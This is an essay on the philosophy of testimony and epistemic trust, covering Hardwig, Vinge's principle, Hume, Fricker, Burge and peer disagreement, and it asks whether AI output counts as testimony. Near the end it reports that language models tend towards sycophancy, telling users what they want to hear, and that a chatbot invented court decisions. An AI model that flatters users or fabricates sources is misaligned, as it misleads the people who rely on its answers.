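# How people come to trust the conclusions of minds as capable as their own

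## What does it mean to trust a mind you cannot check?

Much of what anyone knows about history, science or the news comes from other people. Philosophers call this source testimony, meaning any spoken or written assertion that someone offers to others as true. The speaker often reasons as well as the hearer does, or better, and the hearer cannot predict where that reasoning will lead or prove that it is sound. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief, has a large literature on when it is reasonable to accept the speaker's conclusion anyway. Psychologists study how people actually decide whom to believe, and artificial intelligence researchers have encountered a version of the problem in machines that reason about other machines.

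A well-known case from particle physics is *Charm Photoproduction Cross Section at 20 GeV* (Abe, Bacon and colleagues, 1983), a paper with ninety-nine authors. The team measured how often a beam of high-energy photons, fired into a chamber of hydrogen, produces particles that contain a charm quark. They searched 270,000 particle interactions, found 47 charm events, dropped ten under stricter criteria, and calculated a cross section (a measure of how likely the reaction is) of about 63 nanobarns.

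In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig reports asking William Bugg, who co-wrote a physics article, how a number in it was produced. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then divided up the photographs. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years analyzing roughly a third of the data. Hardwig observes that many co-authors of an article like this do not know how a given number in it was produced.

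Consider one of the 99, who signs her name to a result that depends on the other four groups. She has the training to repeat their analysis, but it would take her longer than a career. Elsewhere she lacks the training too. All the authors were experimentalists, and according to Bugg none of them could have made the revisions to theory that the result might call for. The dependence also reaches outside the team. The cross section is sensitive to how long charmed particles live and how they decay, and Abe and colleagues took the lifetimes from their own earlier article and the decay rates from another physicist's. (Hardwig describes the experiment as a measurement of lifetimes. That is true of the experiment, but the article he reproduces reports the cross section.)

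Hardwig reduces such cases to a formula. Person A has evidence for a proposition p. Person B lacks that evidence, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig argues that B's belief in p is then rational, even if B could not understand A's reasons. Otherwise, he says, a very large share of beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. In research, this kind of dependence forms chains. C learns m from A, and knows that m implies o. D learns n from B and o from C, and knows that n and o together imply p. E learns p from D. Nobody in the chain holds all the evidence for p, so either D and E can know p without possessing the evidence for it, or only the community of five knows p, and Hardwig leaves the reader to choose between these conclusions.

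Hardwig also holds that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows the subject, not evidence for p. This is harder to accept if belief comes in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose B's credence in p is 0.5, and A gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether that answer is yes or no. On hearing A assert p, B should raise that credence to 0.9, and on most accounts anything that justifies such a change is evidence. Hardwig anticipates the objection in a footnote and falls back on a weaker claim, that B's reasons depend logically on A's. That is enough for most of his argument, because if A's reasons are bad, B has no other grounds for believing p.

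How much B should rely on A depends on how likely each is to be right. An epistemic peer is someone about as likely as you to be right on a given question, judged before you know their answer. An epistemic superior is more likely than you to be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), the comparison depends on factors such as ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias, and two people can be peers while differing in several of these if the differences cancel out. Suppose two students often get different answers to the same homework problem. If each has been right in 40% of these disagreements, and both have been wrong in the other 20%, they are peers on the next problem of that kind.

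Deference means letting another's opinion set or guide your own. Hardwig thinks a layperson should usually defer to an expert because, although she may raise objections, only someone with the expert's training can judge whether they succeed. He allows her to refuse if she has reason to think the expert is biased or dishonest.

### Trust and reliance

Everyday English uses "trust" for almost any kind of dependence, but most philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance. The standard example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were allegedly so regular that his neighbours could set their clocks by the time he left his house. They relied on him, but if he had overslept one day they would have had no reason to feel betrayed. Dormandy (2020) explains in *Introduction* that this is because he and they were not in a cooperative relationship. On this view, trust is reliance plus something else that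 makes betrayal possible. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* covers accounts that appeal to the trusted person's self-interest, goodwill or moral integrity, and objections to each.

People can accept a speaker's conclusion without believing that the speaker wishes them well. A patient may believe a surgeon's diagnosis while thinking that the surgeon cares mainly about her own reputation. Goodwill isn't sufficient either, since a man may be sure of his friend's goodwill and still doubt the friend's arithmetic. Dormandy mentions a witness who testifies in a criminal investigation to reduce his own sentence. If he would lose the deal by lying, investigators can have good grounds to believe him without supposing that he wishes them well. For deciding what to believe, goodwill matters as one possible reason, along with self-interest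 and habit, why a speaker would take care and tell the truth.

### Vinge's principle

The obvious way to avoid depending on someone's conclusion is to check it. Fully checking an equal's conclusion means going through the same evidence and the same steps, which takes about as much work as reaching it oneself and removes the reason for asking. Some answers are much easier to verify than to find, since anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a third, but the charm cross section is not one of them. Hardwig suggests that bad faith matters less among peers because they can test each other's arguments and will catch the offender. But they will do so only if somebody does the testing, and he also says that scientists do not repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it seems fishy.

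When the other mind is superior, the hearer may also be unable to follow its reasoning even with unlimited time, and she cannot work out its conclusion beforehand. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, after whom this idea is named, recalls proposing a story about a human with amplified intelligence, to which the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The passage heads the entry on Vingean uncertainty at LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, states that when a domain is too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

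The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If one of its programmers could have predicted, unaided, every move it would make, he could have played those moves himself and been as strong as Deep Blue. None of the programmers was that strong, so none could have predicted every move.

Deep Blue's programmers still had good reason to expect strong play. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit its win over Kasparov to specialised chips working in parallel, a search that looked further along selected lines, a complex method of scoring positions, and a database of grandmaster games. The team understood these parts because they had built them, and they had also tested them. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time from August 1996 on testing and developing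 the machine's chess knowledge. In *Vingean reflection*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that the programmers had a "well-justified but abstract belief" that Deep Blue was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end. But this did not make victory certain. Kasparov had won the first match in 1996, and Deep Blue won the second by only 3.5 to 2.5 (AI Business, *25 Years Ago Today*).

Someone can be unable to predict any of a chess player's moves and still be confident about the result. The LessWrong entry illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a spectator assigns a probability to everything Deep Blue might play before each move. If there are 20 legal moves and she knows no chess, she can give each of them 5%. Her forecasts will then be perfectly calibrated, meaning that one in twenty of the moves she rates at 5% will occur. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random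 according to her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

Surprises should also affect her differently. If Deep Blue plays a move that looks poor to her, she should suspect that it has some merit she missed, but if RandomBlue does, the move is probably just poor. The same goes for human players. The narrator of *Belief in Intelligence* is too weak at chess to predict different moves for Kasparov than for a lesser grandmaster, so his belief that Kasparov is the better player has to show up in the results he expects.

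A commenter on the Arbital entry objects that a person could in principle predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is correct, but the person would have to repeat Deep Blue's computation. Deep Blue examined 100 million to 200 million moves per second, so a person examining one move per second would need more than three years to reproduce one second of its search.

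The principle fails in games as simple as noughts and crosses, where the best play is common knowledge. Even where it holds, it rules out only the prediction of exact moves, and one can still know a good deal about a superior's methods and aims. A more serious worry is that chess may not closely resemble the cases in which people depend on testimony. Anyone can see the result of a chess game on the board, but other laboratories have to check a claimed cross section. Deep Blue's programmers also built its search themselves, and nobody has that kind of access to a colleague's thinking.

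Still, the practical consequence carries over. People must often approve a capable reasoner without being able to predict its exact outputs. They could do so comfortably if they had a formal guarantee, meaning a proof from stated assumptions that the reasoner's conclusions are correct, including those nobody has seen yet. Nobody has such a proof for a human colleague, and logic limits how far any reasoner can prove this about another as strong as itself.

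### Competence, sincerity and independence

Without a full check or a proof, the hearer has to judge the source. Deep Blue's programmers believed that the machine was aiming to win and that it was good at winning. Dormandy similarly holds that human speakers are trustworthy if they are sincere and competent.

Sincerity and competence can fail separately. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, retells the case of a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a postdoctoral fellow's original data after the first exciting findings, and later discovered that he had made up the data behind an apparently groundbreaking result. Doubts about his skill would not have exposed him. An honest colleague may have a faulty instrument, and confidence in his character does not make his results reliable. Experts can also be insincere without lying. Hardwig mentions those who have a stake in the outcome, will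 not admit a mistake, or give in to pressure from others in their field.

The usual definition of a trustworthy speaker leaves out whether the speaker's errors are independent of the hearer's. Errors are independent when one party's mistakes do not make the other's more likely. Suppose two people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and they agree on an answer, the chance that they are right is nearly 99%. If they always go wrong on the same questions, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook, the chance is still 90%, the same as for either person alone.

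The charm experiment shows how hard independence is to get. Abe and colleagues scanned their film twice to estimate how many charm events the scanners were missing, but this estimate is too low if both scans overlook the same faint tracks. They also calculated the cross section by a second method, which needed fewer assumptions about how charmed particles arise and decay, and got consistent values. But both methods used the same 40 decays and the same assumption about which types of charmed particle the beam had produced. That assumption mattered, because the first method gave values from about 48 to 93 nanobarns under the different production models that the team considered.

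Someone who has no view of her own and listens to only one source can ignore independence. Once she compares the source's report with her own reasoning or asks a second expert, she needs the two to be independent.

### How people trust and how they should

Observation can settle whether people accept what others tell them, but whether they are right to do so is a separate question. The senior scientist in Machery's case had trusted her fellow completely, and afterwards she asked herself why she had not been more vigilant.

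Hardwig argues that because scientists depend on one another, either such dependence can yield knowledge or much of science is not knowledge. He concedes that a courageous enough epistemologist could accept the second option. Machery grants that scientists typically trust their collaborators, but denies that they must. He distinguishes trust from reliance by what the hearer assumes, not by whether the hearer can be betrayed. Someone who trusts a colleague's report assumes that the colleague has good reasons for it, while someone who relies on it assumes only that the colleague is able to have good reasons and is trying to. Baseball managers rely in this sense on their best hitters, who still miss more often than they hit. A lost hiker may follow a stranger's hesitant directions and ask again when he meets someone else. Machery argues that science could carry on in the same way, and that researchers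 would be justified in doing so if they chose whom to rely on by genuine signs of competence and intention.

The fact that someone competent was trying to get it right is a more convincing reason to trust one collaborator's work than a result that depends on many collaborators. If a result needs ten contributions to be right, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. At 99% each, it is about 90%. So an article with 99 authors deserves much confidence only if readers can assume much more about each contribution than competence and effort.

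*Moral trust & scientific collaboration* argues that scientists' trust in their colleagues' moral motives is a key part of what makes collaboration rational. Dormandy supports a similar view by citing a later paper by Hardwig, who argued that professional sanctions deter fraud poorly because science is too fragmented for experts in one field to check on those in another. If sanctions are that weak and most researchers are honest anyway, something other than fear of exposure must keep them honest. But a researcher may still lack good grounds to assume that the particular colleague whose numbers she is about to use is honest.

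## Why may we believe what another person tells us?

Philosophers disagree about whether you need positive reasons to think a person is reliable before you may believe what they tell you. Suppose a stranger tells you that your team won last night, and you know nothing that counts for or against believing her. Reductionists hold that you do need such reasons, and that the reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that you may believe her unless you have reason to doubt what she says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces the dispute to two eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers, the reductionist David Hume and the non-reductionist Thomas Reid. Reductionism gets its name from the claim that the justification for believing testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. On this view, you hear the stranger's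 words, remember that such reports have usually turned out true, and infer that this one is true too.

### Hume's argument and Coady's circle

In his essay on miracles, Hume argues that our confidence in witnesses comes from having observed the "usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) treats the essay as the classic source for reductionism. On this view, a report is evidence in the way that smoke is evidence of fire. The view is attractive because it explains why people believe some reports and not others. A traveller who has usually found timetables right and fishermen's stories exaggerated can trust the timetables more. If someone reports a miracle, she can ask whether it is more likely that the miracle happened or that the witness is mistaken or lying.

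C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), asked whose observations Hume had in mind. If Hume meant each person's own, hardly anyone has made enough of them, because a hearer would need to have checked a fair sample of reports about history, medicine and biology, and few people have the time or training. If he meant the accumulated experience of humankind, the hearer knows about most of it only because other people have told her. If Alice tells her something, she could check it by asking Bill, but she needs a reason to trust Bill. If she asks Carly about Bill, she must either find a fourth person to vouch for Carly or go back to Alice.

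The reasoning is slightly less circular than this suggests, because a hearer can learn something from whether speakers agree without first trusting any of them. She might ask two strangers, separately, which of ten roads leads to the station, and hear the same answer from both. If both were guessing, they would agree one time in ten. If each gives the right answer nine times in ten, they would agree about 81% of the time. Their agreement is therefore evidence that they are reliable, since it is about eight times as likely if they are reliable as if they are guessing. She has used only what she heard and her knowledge that the two did not confer. But a rumour that both strangers had heard would also make them agree, and she would have to repeat the test for every subject on which she wants to believe people.

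Coady also argued that Hume's question cannot really arise. To check whether reports match the facts, someone must first recognise which utterances are reports and know what they mean. Coady imagined Martians whose reports never match the facts. A visiting anthropologist might try to learn their word for "tree" by noting when they use it, but if they never use it when there is a tree nearby, she has no grounds for translating it that way, or for thinking that they are reporting anything. The argument draws on the American philosopher Donald Davidson. O'Brien explains in *Gullible Yet Intelligible* that Davidson held that nobody can interpret another person without assuming that most of what that person believes is true.

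If Coady is right, there could not be a language in which nobody ever tells the truth. But its speakers could still say a great deal that is false. The Martians could be right about trees and food and wrong about everything in their history books, and the anthropologist would still learn their language.

Reid defended default trust in what others say by comparing it to trust in perception. People believe their eyes without first proving them reliable, and any proof would have to use perception at some point. Reid thought that people are also naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe others, with some sense of when not to believe them, and that they may likewise rely on these dispositions without first proving them reliable. The comparison is weakest where interests conflict, because a car dealer may profit from deceiving a buyer, while the buyer's eyesight has no interests of its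 own.

### Fricker's local version

In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) defends a form of reductionism that Coady's circularity objection does not obviously defeat. She denies that "Someone told me so" could fully justify a belief, and considers hearers gullible if they simply presume that speakers are trustworthy. But as Michaelian (2010) explains, she requires hearers to establish only that the particular speaker is reliable, not that people in general are. They can often do this without relying on a third party's word. If a friend says he has a new puppy, you can go and look, and after a few such checks you know how far to trust what he says about pets.

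Like Dormandy, Fricker calls a speaker trustworthy if she is sincere and competent. As DuVall describes it, the hearer is supposed to judge this by looking for the best explanation of why the speaker said what she did. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, she may be joking, may have lost her mind, or may have seen some. The hearer should believe her only if the best explanation is that she means what she says and is in a position to know.

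Jennifer Lackey, who is not a reductionist, offers one of the better cases for Fricker's side. She imagines that aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, which seems to record that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no evidence that the aliens are lying or mistaken, so the non-reductionist rule allows the reader to believe the notebook, but most people think the reader shouldn't.

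Critics reply that Fricker's requirement rules out too much. A traveller in a foreign country who asks a passer-by the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, although she knows almost nothing about him. A three-year-old has not lived long enough to check her parents' record. There is also psychological evidence that people are poor at telling when a statement is false, so many adults would lack the reasons Fricker demands. The philosopher Tim Kenyon replies that the traveller can gather a lot from the context. She may know, for example, that people usually know their own streets and gain nothing by misdirecting visitors. Fricker makes an exception for children, allowing them to believe what they are told while they are still developing.

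The exception is larger than it looks, because much of what a child believes by the time she has grown up about who knows what (that doctors study medicine, that journals reject bad articles) is what people have told her. The physicist who signs the charm paper has reasons to trust the other four groups, such as their degrees, their publications and what colleagues say about them, but she knows nearly all of this through testimony too. If her reasons must not rest on testimony at any point, she is not justified in believing the paper's result, and if they are allowed to, testimony has not been reduced to anything else. Fricker can still be right that the physicist should assess the people she relies on, and this seems to be the part of Fricker's view most worth keeping.

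Some non-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, accept something similar. They hold that hearers need no positive reasons but must watch for signs of error or deceit. In an ordinary conversation, a hearer who does this is hard to tell from one who follows Fricker's advice. The difference becomes clear in the case of the aliens' notebook, where the reader has no reason either to trust or to distrust what it says.

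### Burge's acceptance principle

Tyler Burge, in *Content Preservation* (1993), tried to derive default trust from the nature of reason. His acceptance principle is that people are entitled to believe whatever they understand and someone presents to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons against it. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs the argument for it as follows:

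1. An intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, since producing one takes beliefs, intentions and the use of reasons.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, since a being counts as rational only if its ways of forming beliefs usually lead to true ones in normal conditions.
3. So an intelligible message is a sign of truth.

Both signs can mislead, so the principle makes an exception when there are stronger reasons not to believe the source. The source doesn't have to be human for the argument to work. Graham remarks that it would apply equally to a Martian or "an intelligent blob".

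The obvious difficulty is lying, since a rational being may have true beliefs and find it useful to state false ones. Burge conceded this, but replied that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests, so a liar falls short of full rationality in one respect. A hearer who sees no sign of special motives may presume that the speaker is not falling short in this way.

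Graham agrees with the acceptance principle but denies that Burge has shown it to hold a priori, that is, independently of experience. A thing can seldom fulfil its function, as almost no sperm fertilise an egg. So even if reason has the function of presenting truth to other people, rational beings might not do so reliably. People also learned much of what they report through perception, and by 2003 Burge had given up the claim that perception is necessarily reliable in normal conditions. Graham also argues that reason could have the function of supporting truth, which a silent thinker could fulfil, without the further function of telling others the truth.

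The point about functions seems to defeat the a priori argument. That leaves the possibility that human testimony is reliable because of how people happen to live together, with reputations to protect and a need for one another's help. An ordinary hearer may not need to know this to be entitled to her beliefs. But anyone who wants to defend the principle, or extend it to a new kind of speaker, needs such facts, and Hume would have agreed with that much.

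### Giving one's word

Hume and Fricker both treat a statement as evidence, roughly as a detective treats a fingerprint. In *Getting told and being believed*, Moran (2005) argues that this leaves out something central, that the hearer believes the speaker and not merely the statement. Edward Hinchman defends a similar position. On their assurance view, a friend who tells you that the ice cream shop is open gives you her word and invites you to trust her. Your fingerprint in the shop is evidence that you were there whether or not you meant to leave it, but your friend's assurance counts in favour of her claim only because she intended it to. Defenders of the view conclude that her assurance is not evidence at all. According to Nickel, a hearer who believes Frost when he says that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library does not weigh his claim along with the rest of her evidence.

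The view fits the distinction between trust and reliance well. If your friend was careless about the shop, you can complain to her in a way that Kant's neighbours could not have complained to him. If someone challenges your belief, you can also refer them to her.

Lackey objects with a case of eavesdropping. Evelyn overhears your friend telling you about the shop. She knows as much about your friend as you do and judges what people say equally well. Nobody has assured her of anything, but her belief seems just as well justified as yours. Children are a further objection to Hinchman's definition of telling, which requires the hearer to recognise what the speaker intends the hearer to recognise. Most children cannot think about other minds in this nested way until they are about five or six, but they learn from their parents long before that.

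One could answer the case of Evelyn by saying that an assurance matters because it is good evidence. Your friend expects blame if she is wrong, so she has a motive to take care, and Evelyn benefits from that motive as much as you do. This answer gives up Moran's claim that assurance differs in kind from evidence, but it still accepts that you, unlike Evelyn, have been let down if the shop is closed.

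### Learning what the speaker does not know

Hardwig's formula for rational dependence requires the person you depend on to have good reasons for believing what she says. Many philosophers, including Hardwig, go further and hold that a hearer can learn something from a speaker only if the speaker knows it. Testimony would then resemble memory, which on the usual view can preserve knowledge but not create it.

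Lackey's best-known counterexample, in *Learning from Words* (2008), is a creationist schoolteacher called Stella. She has read the textbooks on evolution, but her religious commitments keep her from believing them. In a biology lesson she still tells her fourth-grade pupils that Homo sapiens evolved from Homo erectus, and they believe her. They now seem to know this, although Stella herself does not, because knowing something requires believing it.

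A defender of the transmission view can say that the pupils got their knowledge from biologists and Stella merely passed it along, but that reply does not work for another of Lackey's cases. A reliable eye doctor mistakenly tells Persia that her eye drops will make her vision untrustworthy for three hours. Persia ignores him, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells her friend Fred about it. Given what the doctor said, she is not justified in believing her eyes, so she arguably does not know that there was a badger. Fred has heard nothing about the drops and has good reason to trust her, so he arguably does know, even though no expert earlier in the chain supplied the knowledge.

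Both cases can be disputed. Someone could insist, for example, that Fred is merely lucky. But Stella is also a problem for the usual definition of a trustworthy speaker, because she is not sincere. Her pupils can rely on her because she sticks to the textbook and the textbook is right. If the school adopted a bad textbook, she would presumably teach that just as faithfully. The hearer needs a dependable connection between what the speaker says and the truth. Sincerity combined with competence is the most familiar way to get one, but there are others.

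### From trust in oneself to trust in others

Another argument for default trust starts from the trust we place in ourselves. Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), and Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), both note that nobody can prove her own faculties reliable without using them. If I test my memory against my diary, I rely on my eyesight and on remembering that the diary is mine. I trust my faculties anyway, and it would be odd to call this irrational. But other people have much the same faculties. Zagzebski adds that they have the same natural desire for truth, and Foley adds that my opinions came largely from other people, so if they were generally unreliable, I would be too. Unless I can point to a relevant difference, I am inconsistent if I trust myself and give their opinions no weight.

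The conclusion is only that another person's belief gives me some reason to believe the same thing, and other considerations can outweigh that reason. Foley thinks this reason normally lapses if I have already reached a conflicting opinion. Zagzebski's account of authority goes much further, allowing another person's belief to replace my own reasons.

A critic may say that self-trust is reasonable only because it is unavoidable, since even someone who doubts all her faculties has to use them to doubt. She does not have to believe a passer-by's directions, because she can suspend judgment and look for a map. If the critic is right, the reasonableness of self-trust does not show that it is reasonable to trust other people.

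Foley and Zagzebski have a partial answer to the critic. We can't stop trusting other people altogether, just as we can't stop trusting ourselves altogether. Someone who stopped trusting others would have to give up most of what she believes, including her own date of birth. Self-trust is also optional in particular cases, as when I doubt my memory of where I left the keys. So the two kinds of trust are more alike than the critic allows. But a hearer usually wants to know whether to believe this speaker now, and the argument gives her little more than a starting point for deciding that.

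Other people's faculties are similar to mine, which gives me reason to respect their beliefs. But a speaker gives me only her assertion, which may not express what she believes. I have no such worry about my own beliefs, so the self-trust argument needs a separate premise about honesty, much as Burge's did.

The premise that others are like me is also open to doubt. Two people may agree about the colour of everything they discuss until someone shows them a red berry among green leaves and one of them turns out to be colour-blind. Foley's point about the origin of my opinions supports the premise for parents and teachers, but less so for a stranger whose opinions came from a different upbringing. Where others are like me, I have a reason to trust them, but their agreement is a less useful check on my reasoning, because minds that work in the same way tend to make the same mistakes.

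### Shared standards of reasoning

Sinan Dogramaci and Sophie Horowitz, in *An Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* (2016), offer a reason why people might share standards. They defend uniqueness, the thesis that any given body of evidence makes only one response rational. Their argument starts from the fact that people ordinarily criticise one another's beliefs as irrational. This takes effort, and it would be strange if it had no benefit. Dogramaci and Horowitz think the benefit is a division of labour. If everyone responds to evidence in the same way, I can adopt the conclusion you drew from evidence I have never seen, because I would have drawn it myself.

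An example shows why they think this requires uniqueness. Suppose two perfectly rational detectives study the same file, and one is 90% confident that the butler did it while the other is 30% confident. If that is possible, hearing that a rational detective suspects the butler tells me little about what I would have thought after reading the file. I would first have to find out which standards the detective uses, and I would lose much of the benefit of asking.

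This explains well why shared standards are useful, but it does not establish that only one set of standards is rational. People who all happened to reason in the same permissible way would get the same benefit, just as drivers are safe whether they all keep left or all keep right. Agreement also does not make the standards good, since astrologers can rely on one another to read a birth chart in the same way. Someone who shares my standards tells me what I would have concluded myself. This helps me only if my own conclusions tend to be true, so the shared-standards argument depends on self-trust.

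Trusting people because they seem to reason as we do can also mislead us, since the similarity may be only apparent. People learn standards of reasoning from examples and correct each other on familiar cases. Two people who have agreed on every case so far may have learned different rules, and they will find out only when they meet a case where the rules give different answers.

### Is an AI system's output testimony?

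A driver turns left when her phone's navigation voice says "turn left." Fricker (2023), in *Real and Fake Testimony*, calls such messages fake testimony. They achieve what the system's makers intended by imitating an act of communication, but no such act takes place. Most definitions of testimony support her because they require the speaker to intend to communicate, as Bell (2026) points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. Bell presumes that current AI systems have no genuine mental states, but allows that nobody can be certain of this.

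Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, similarly conclude that a machine's output gives no reason for belief unless some person accepts responsibility for it. They follow Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means committing oneself to defend it and to act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave has not really asserted it. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot take on such commitments, because nobody can make sense of punishing a machine or of a machine feeling remorse. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, likewise argues that assertions always create commitments and that a chatbot's output lacks a speaker who is responsible for it.

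The usual alternative is to treat the output as an instrument reading. Someone who believes a thermometer relies on knowing how it works or on how accurate its past readings were, not on its sincerity. But a thermometer measures one thing in one way. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, observes that a chatbot's accuracy depends on the topic and the wording of the question, and can change when its developers adjust it, so a single error rate is not very informative. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, places beliefs formed from such output in a separate category, which he calls technology-based. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* defends the idea of AI testimony and argues that Freiman's further notion of "quasi-testimony" is unnecessary.

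American courts face a practical version of this question. A rule of evidence proposed in 2025 would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the reliability standards that apply to experts. The rule exempts simple scientific instruments, but at a hearing in January 2026, one speaker complained that the draft gave too little guidance on what counts as one (U.S. Courts, 2026).

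The label matters little to a reductionist. She needs positive reasons to expect true answers whether the source is a person or a machine, and a record of correct answers to questions of the same kind would provide them. Fricker's method needs some adjustment, because the best explanation of a system's output will involve its training and its owner's commercial interests instead of a speaker's character. DuVall concludes that a language model can be a credible expert under the right conditions but not a credible "standard testifier", the sort of source one believes merely on its say-so. (His introduction makes the milder claim that trusting a model in the ordinary way takes a lot of work on the hearer's part.) A local reductionist should find this combination natural, because good evidence about a system's answers in chemistry is not evidence about its answers on everything else.

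Burge's principle is harder to apply to machines. If only rational beings could produce intelligible messages, a fluent answer from a machine would be a sign of reason and so of truth. Magnus argues that a chatbot's fluency is no such sign. People who can write like a physicist have usually learned some physics, whereas a model trained to imitate text can acquire the style without the knowledge. His further claim, that a chatbot could never be an authority because it has a model of discourse and none of the world, is much less convincing. His main illustration is a language model trained on chess games and on commentary and chatter about chess, which he expects to make occasional illegal moves. That would show that its grasp of the board is unreliable, not that it has none, and Magnus himself reports evidence that a model trained only on records of Othello games represents the board internally.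 He also mentions a 2023 case in which lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, but ChatGPT could not look up decisions at the time, and many systems now search for sources before they answer. In any case, we can test whether a system is right about physics without settling what it has a model of.

A follower of Burge could reply that a system which reasons well is a rational source, so the principle covers it as it would cover the Martian. This reply depends on inferring honesty from rationality, which was already the weak point of the argument for human beings. The inference is weaker still for language models, which, as Bell notes, tend towards sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear. Graham's account also weakens the reply, because the normal conditions for understanding speech are those in which people evolved and learned to talk, when all the speakers were human.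 On Burge's view, entitlement survives when conditions change without the hearer's noticing, so a user who mistakes a machine's message for a person's may still be entitled to accept it. But if she knows that it came from a machine, she has a reason to ask for further support before accepting it.

On the assurance view, if machines cannot give their word, their output does not count as telling anyone anything until a person or a company vouches for it. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a forum post, recommends a matching norm, that people should not share a model's text as though someone had written it. But Evelyn's case counts against the stronger claim that output nobody has vouched for gives no reason for belief. She had no assurance either, and was justified because the speaker was reliable. Similarly, a barometer that has been right for years gives its owner a reason to take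 an umbrella, even if the manufacturer has gone out of business. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that the owner then takes responsibility for relying on it. That seems correct, but it means that the responsible person can simply be the user.

If Stella, the creationist teacher in Lackey's example, can give her pupils knowledge of evolution from a textbook she does not believe, then a system's lack of beliefs does not by itself prevent people from learning from it. But the system still needs a reliable source, as Stella has in her textbook. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model trained on text learns from human testimony without gaining the standing of a testifier, and that testimony supports the model's claims only if corrections made by checking the facts survive data selection and training. A model that has learned both the textbook and creationist objections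 to it, with nothing to make it favour the textbook, is a less reliable source than Stella.

The self-trust and shared-standards arguments depend on how closely AI systems resemble the people who use them. The systems resemble people because they learned from what people wrote, but conversation alone is a poor guide to how deep the resemblance goes, and asking the system does not help much. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, finds that language models' descriptions of their own minds change with the framing. Models usually answer no when asked directly whether they are conscious, may answer yes when told to ignore their guidelines, and often describe a human life when asked to keep a diary. Šekrst proposes that such a report can count as evidence only if it refers to the state in question and was partly caused by it. Reports from models trained only to predict text fail the first condition.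 Reports from fully trained models still depend on the framing and do not vary with the state they are supposed to describe.

Bell suggests setting the question of classification aside and modeling an AI system as if it were a human testifier, much as scientists use analogies between different physical systems. We can then apply what philosophers have worked out about human experts wherever the two are similar in the relevant respects. This is sensible, but the user still has to find out which respects those are. A chatbot may resemble a well-read colleague in the range of questions it can answer but differ in what happens to it after a wrong answer. If we believed the colleague because she had a reputation to lose, the analogy doesn't justify believing the chatbot.

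## What should equals do when they disagree or agree?

Five friends finish dinner, agree on a 20% tip and decide to split the bill evenly. One of them works out in her head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right as often as the other. Neither is tired or has had more wine than the other, and both feel as sure as usual. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, concludes that the first friend should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45, until she is about equally confident in both.

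According to the equal weight view, peers who disagree should always give each other's opinions as much weight as their own. Richard Feldman, who defends the view, holds that if two equally careful people draw opposite conclusions from the same information, both should suspend judgment. Kelly (2011) quotes Feldman in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* and argues that the view is false. In *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, Chen and Worsnip place the positions on a spectrum, from extreme conciliationists, who say that a peer's disagreement always requires you to suspend judgment or become much less confident, to extreme steadfast philosophers, who say that disagreement is never in itself a reason to change your mind.

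### The case for equal weight

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that favouring your own answer when an equal disagrees leads to an absurd result. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, you consider her exactly as good a judge as you are, and nobody tells you the official results. If you may be 70% confident that you are right whenever the two of you disagree, then after a hundred disagreements you should expect to have been right in about 70 of them. You would then have excellent evidence that you are the better judge, merely from noticing that she disagreed with you. This is absurd even if you really are the better judge, because you could not have learned that by comparing your verdicts with hers.

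Christensen compares equals who disagree to two people whose watches are the same make and have equally good records. One watch reads 4:10 and the other 4:20. The disagreement gives the owner of the first watch some evidence that her friend's is fast, but just as much evidence that her own is slow, so the fact that she is wearing one of them gives her no reason to favor it.

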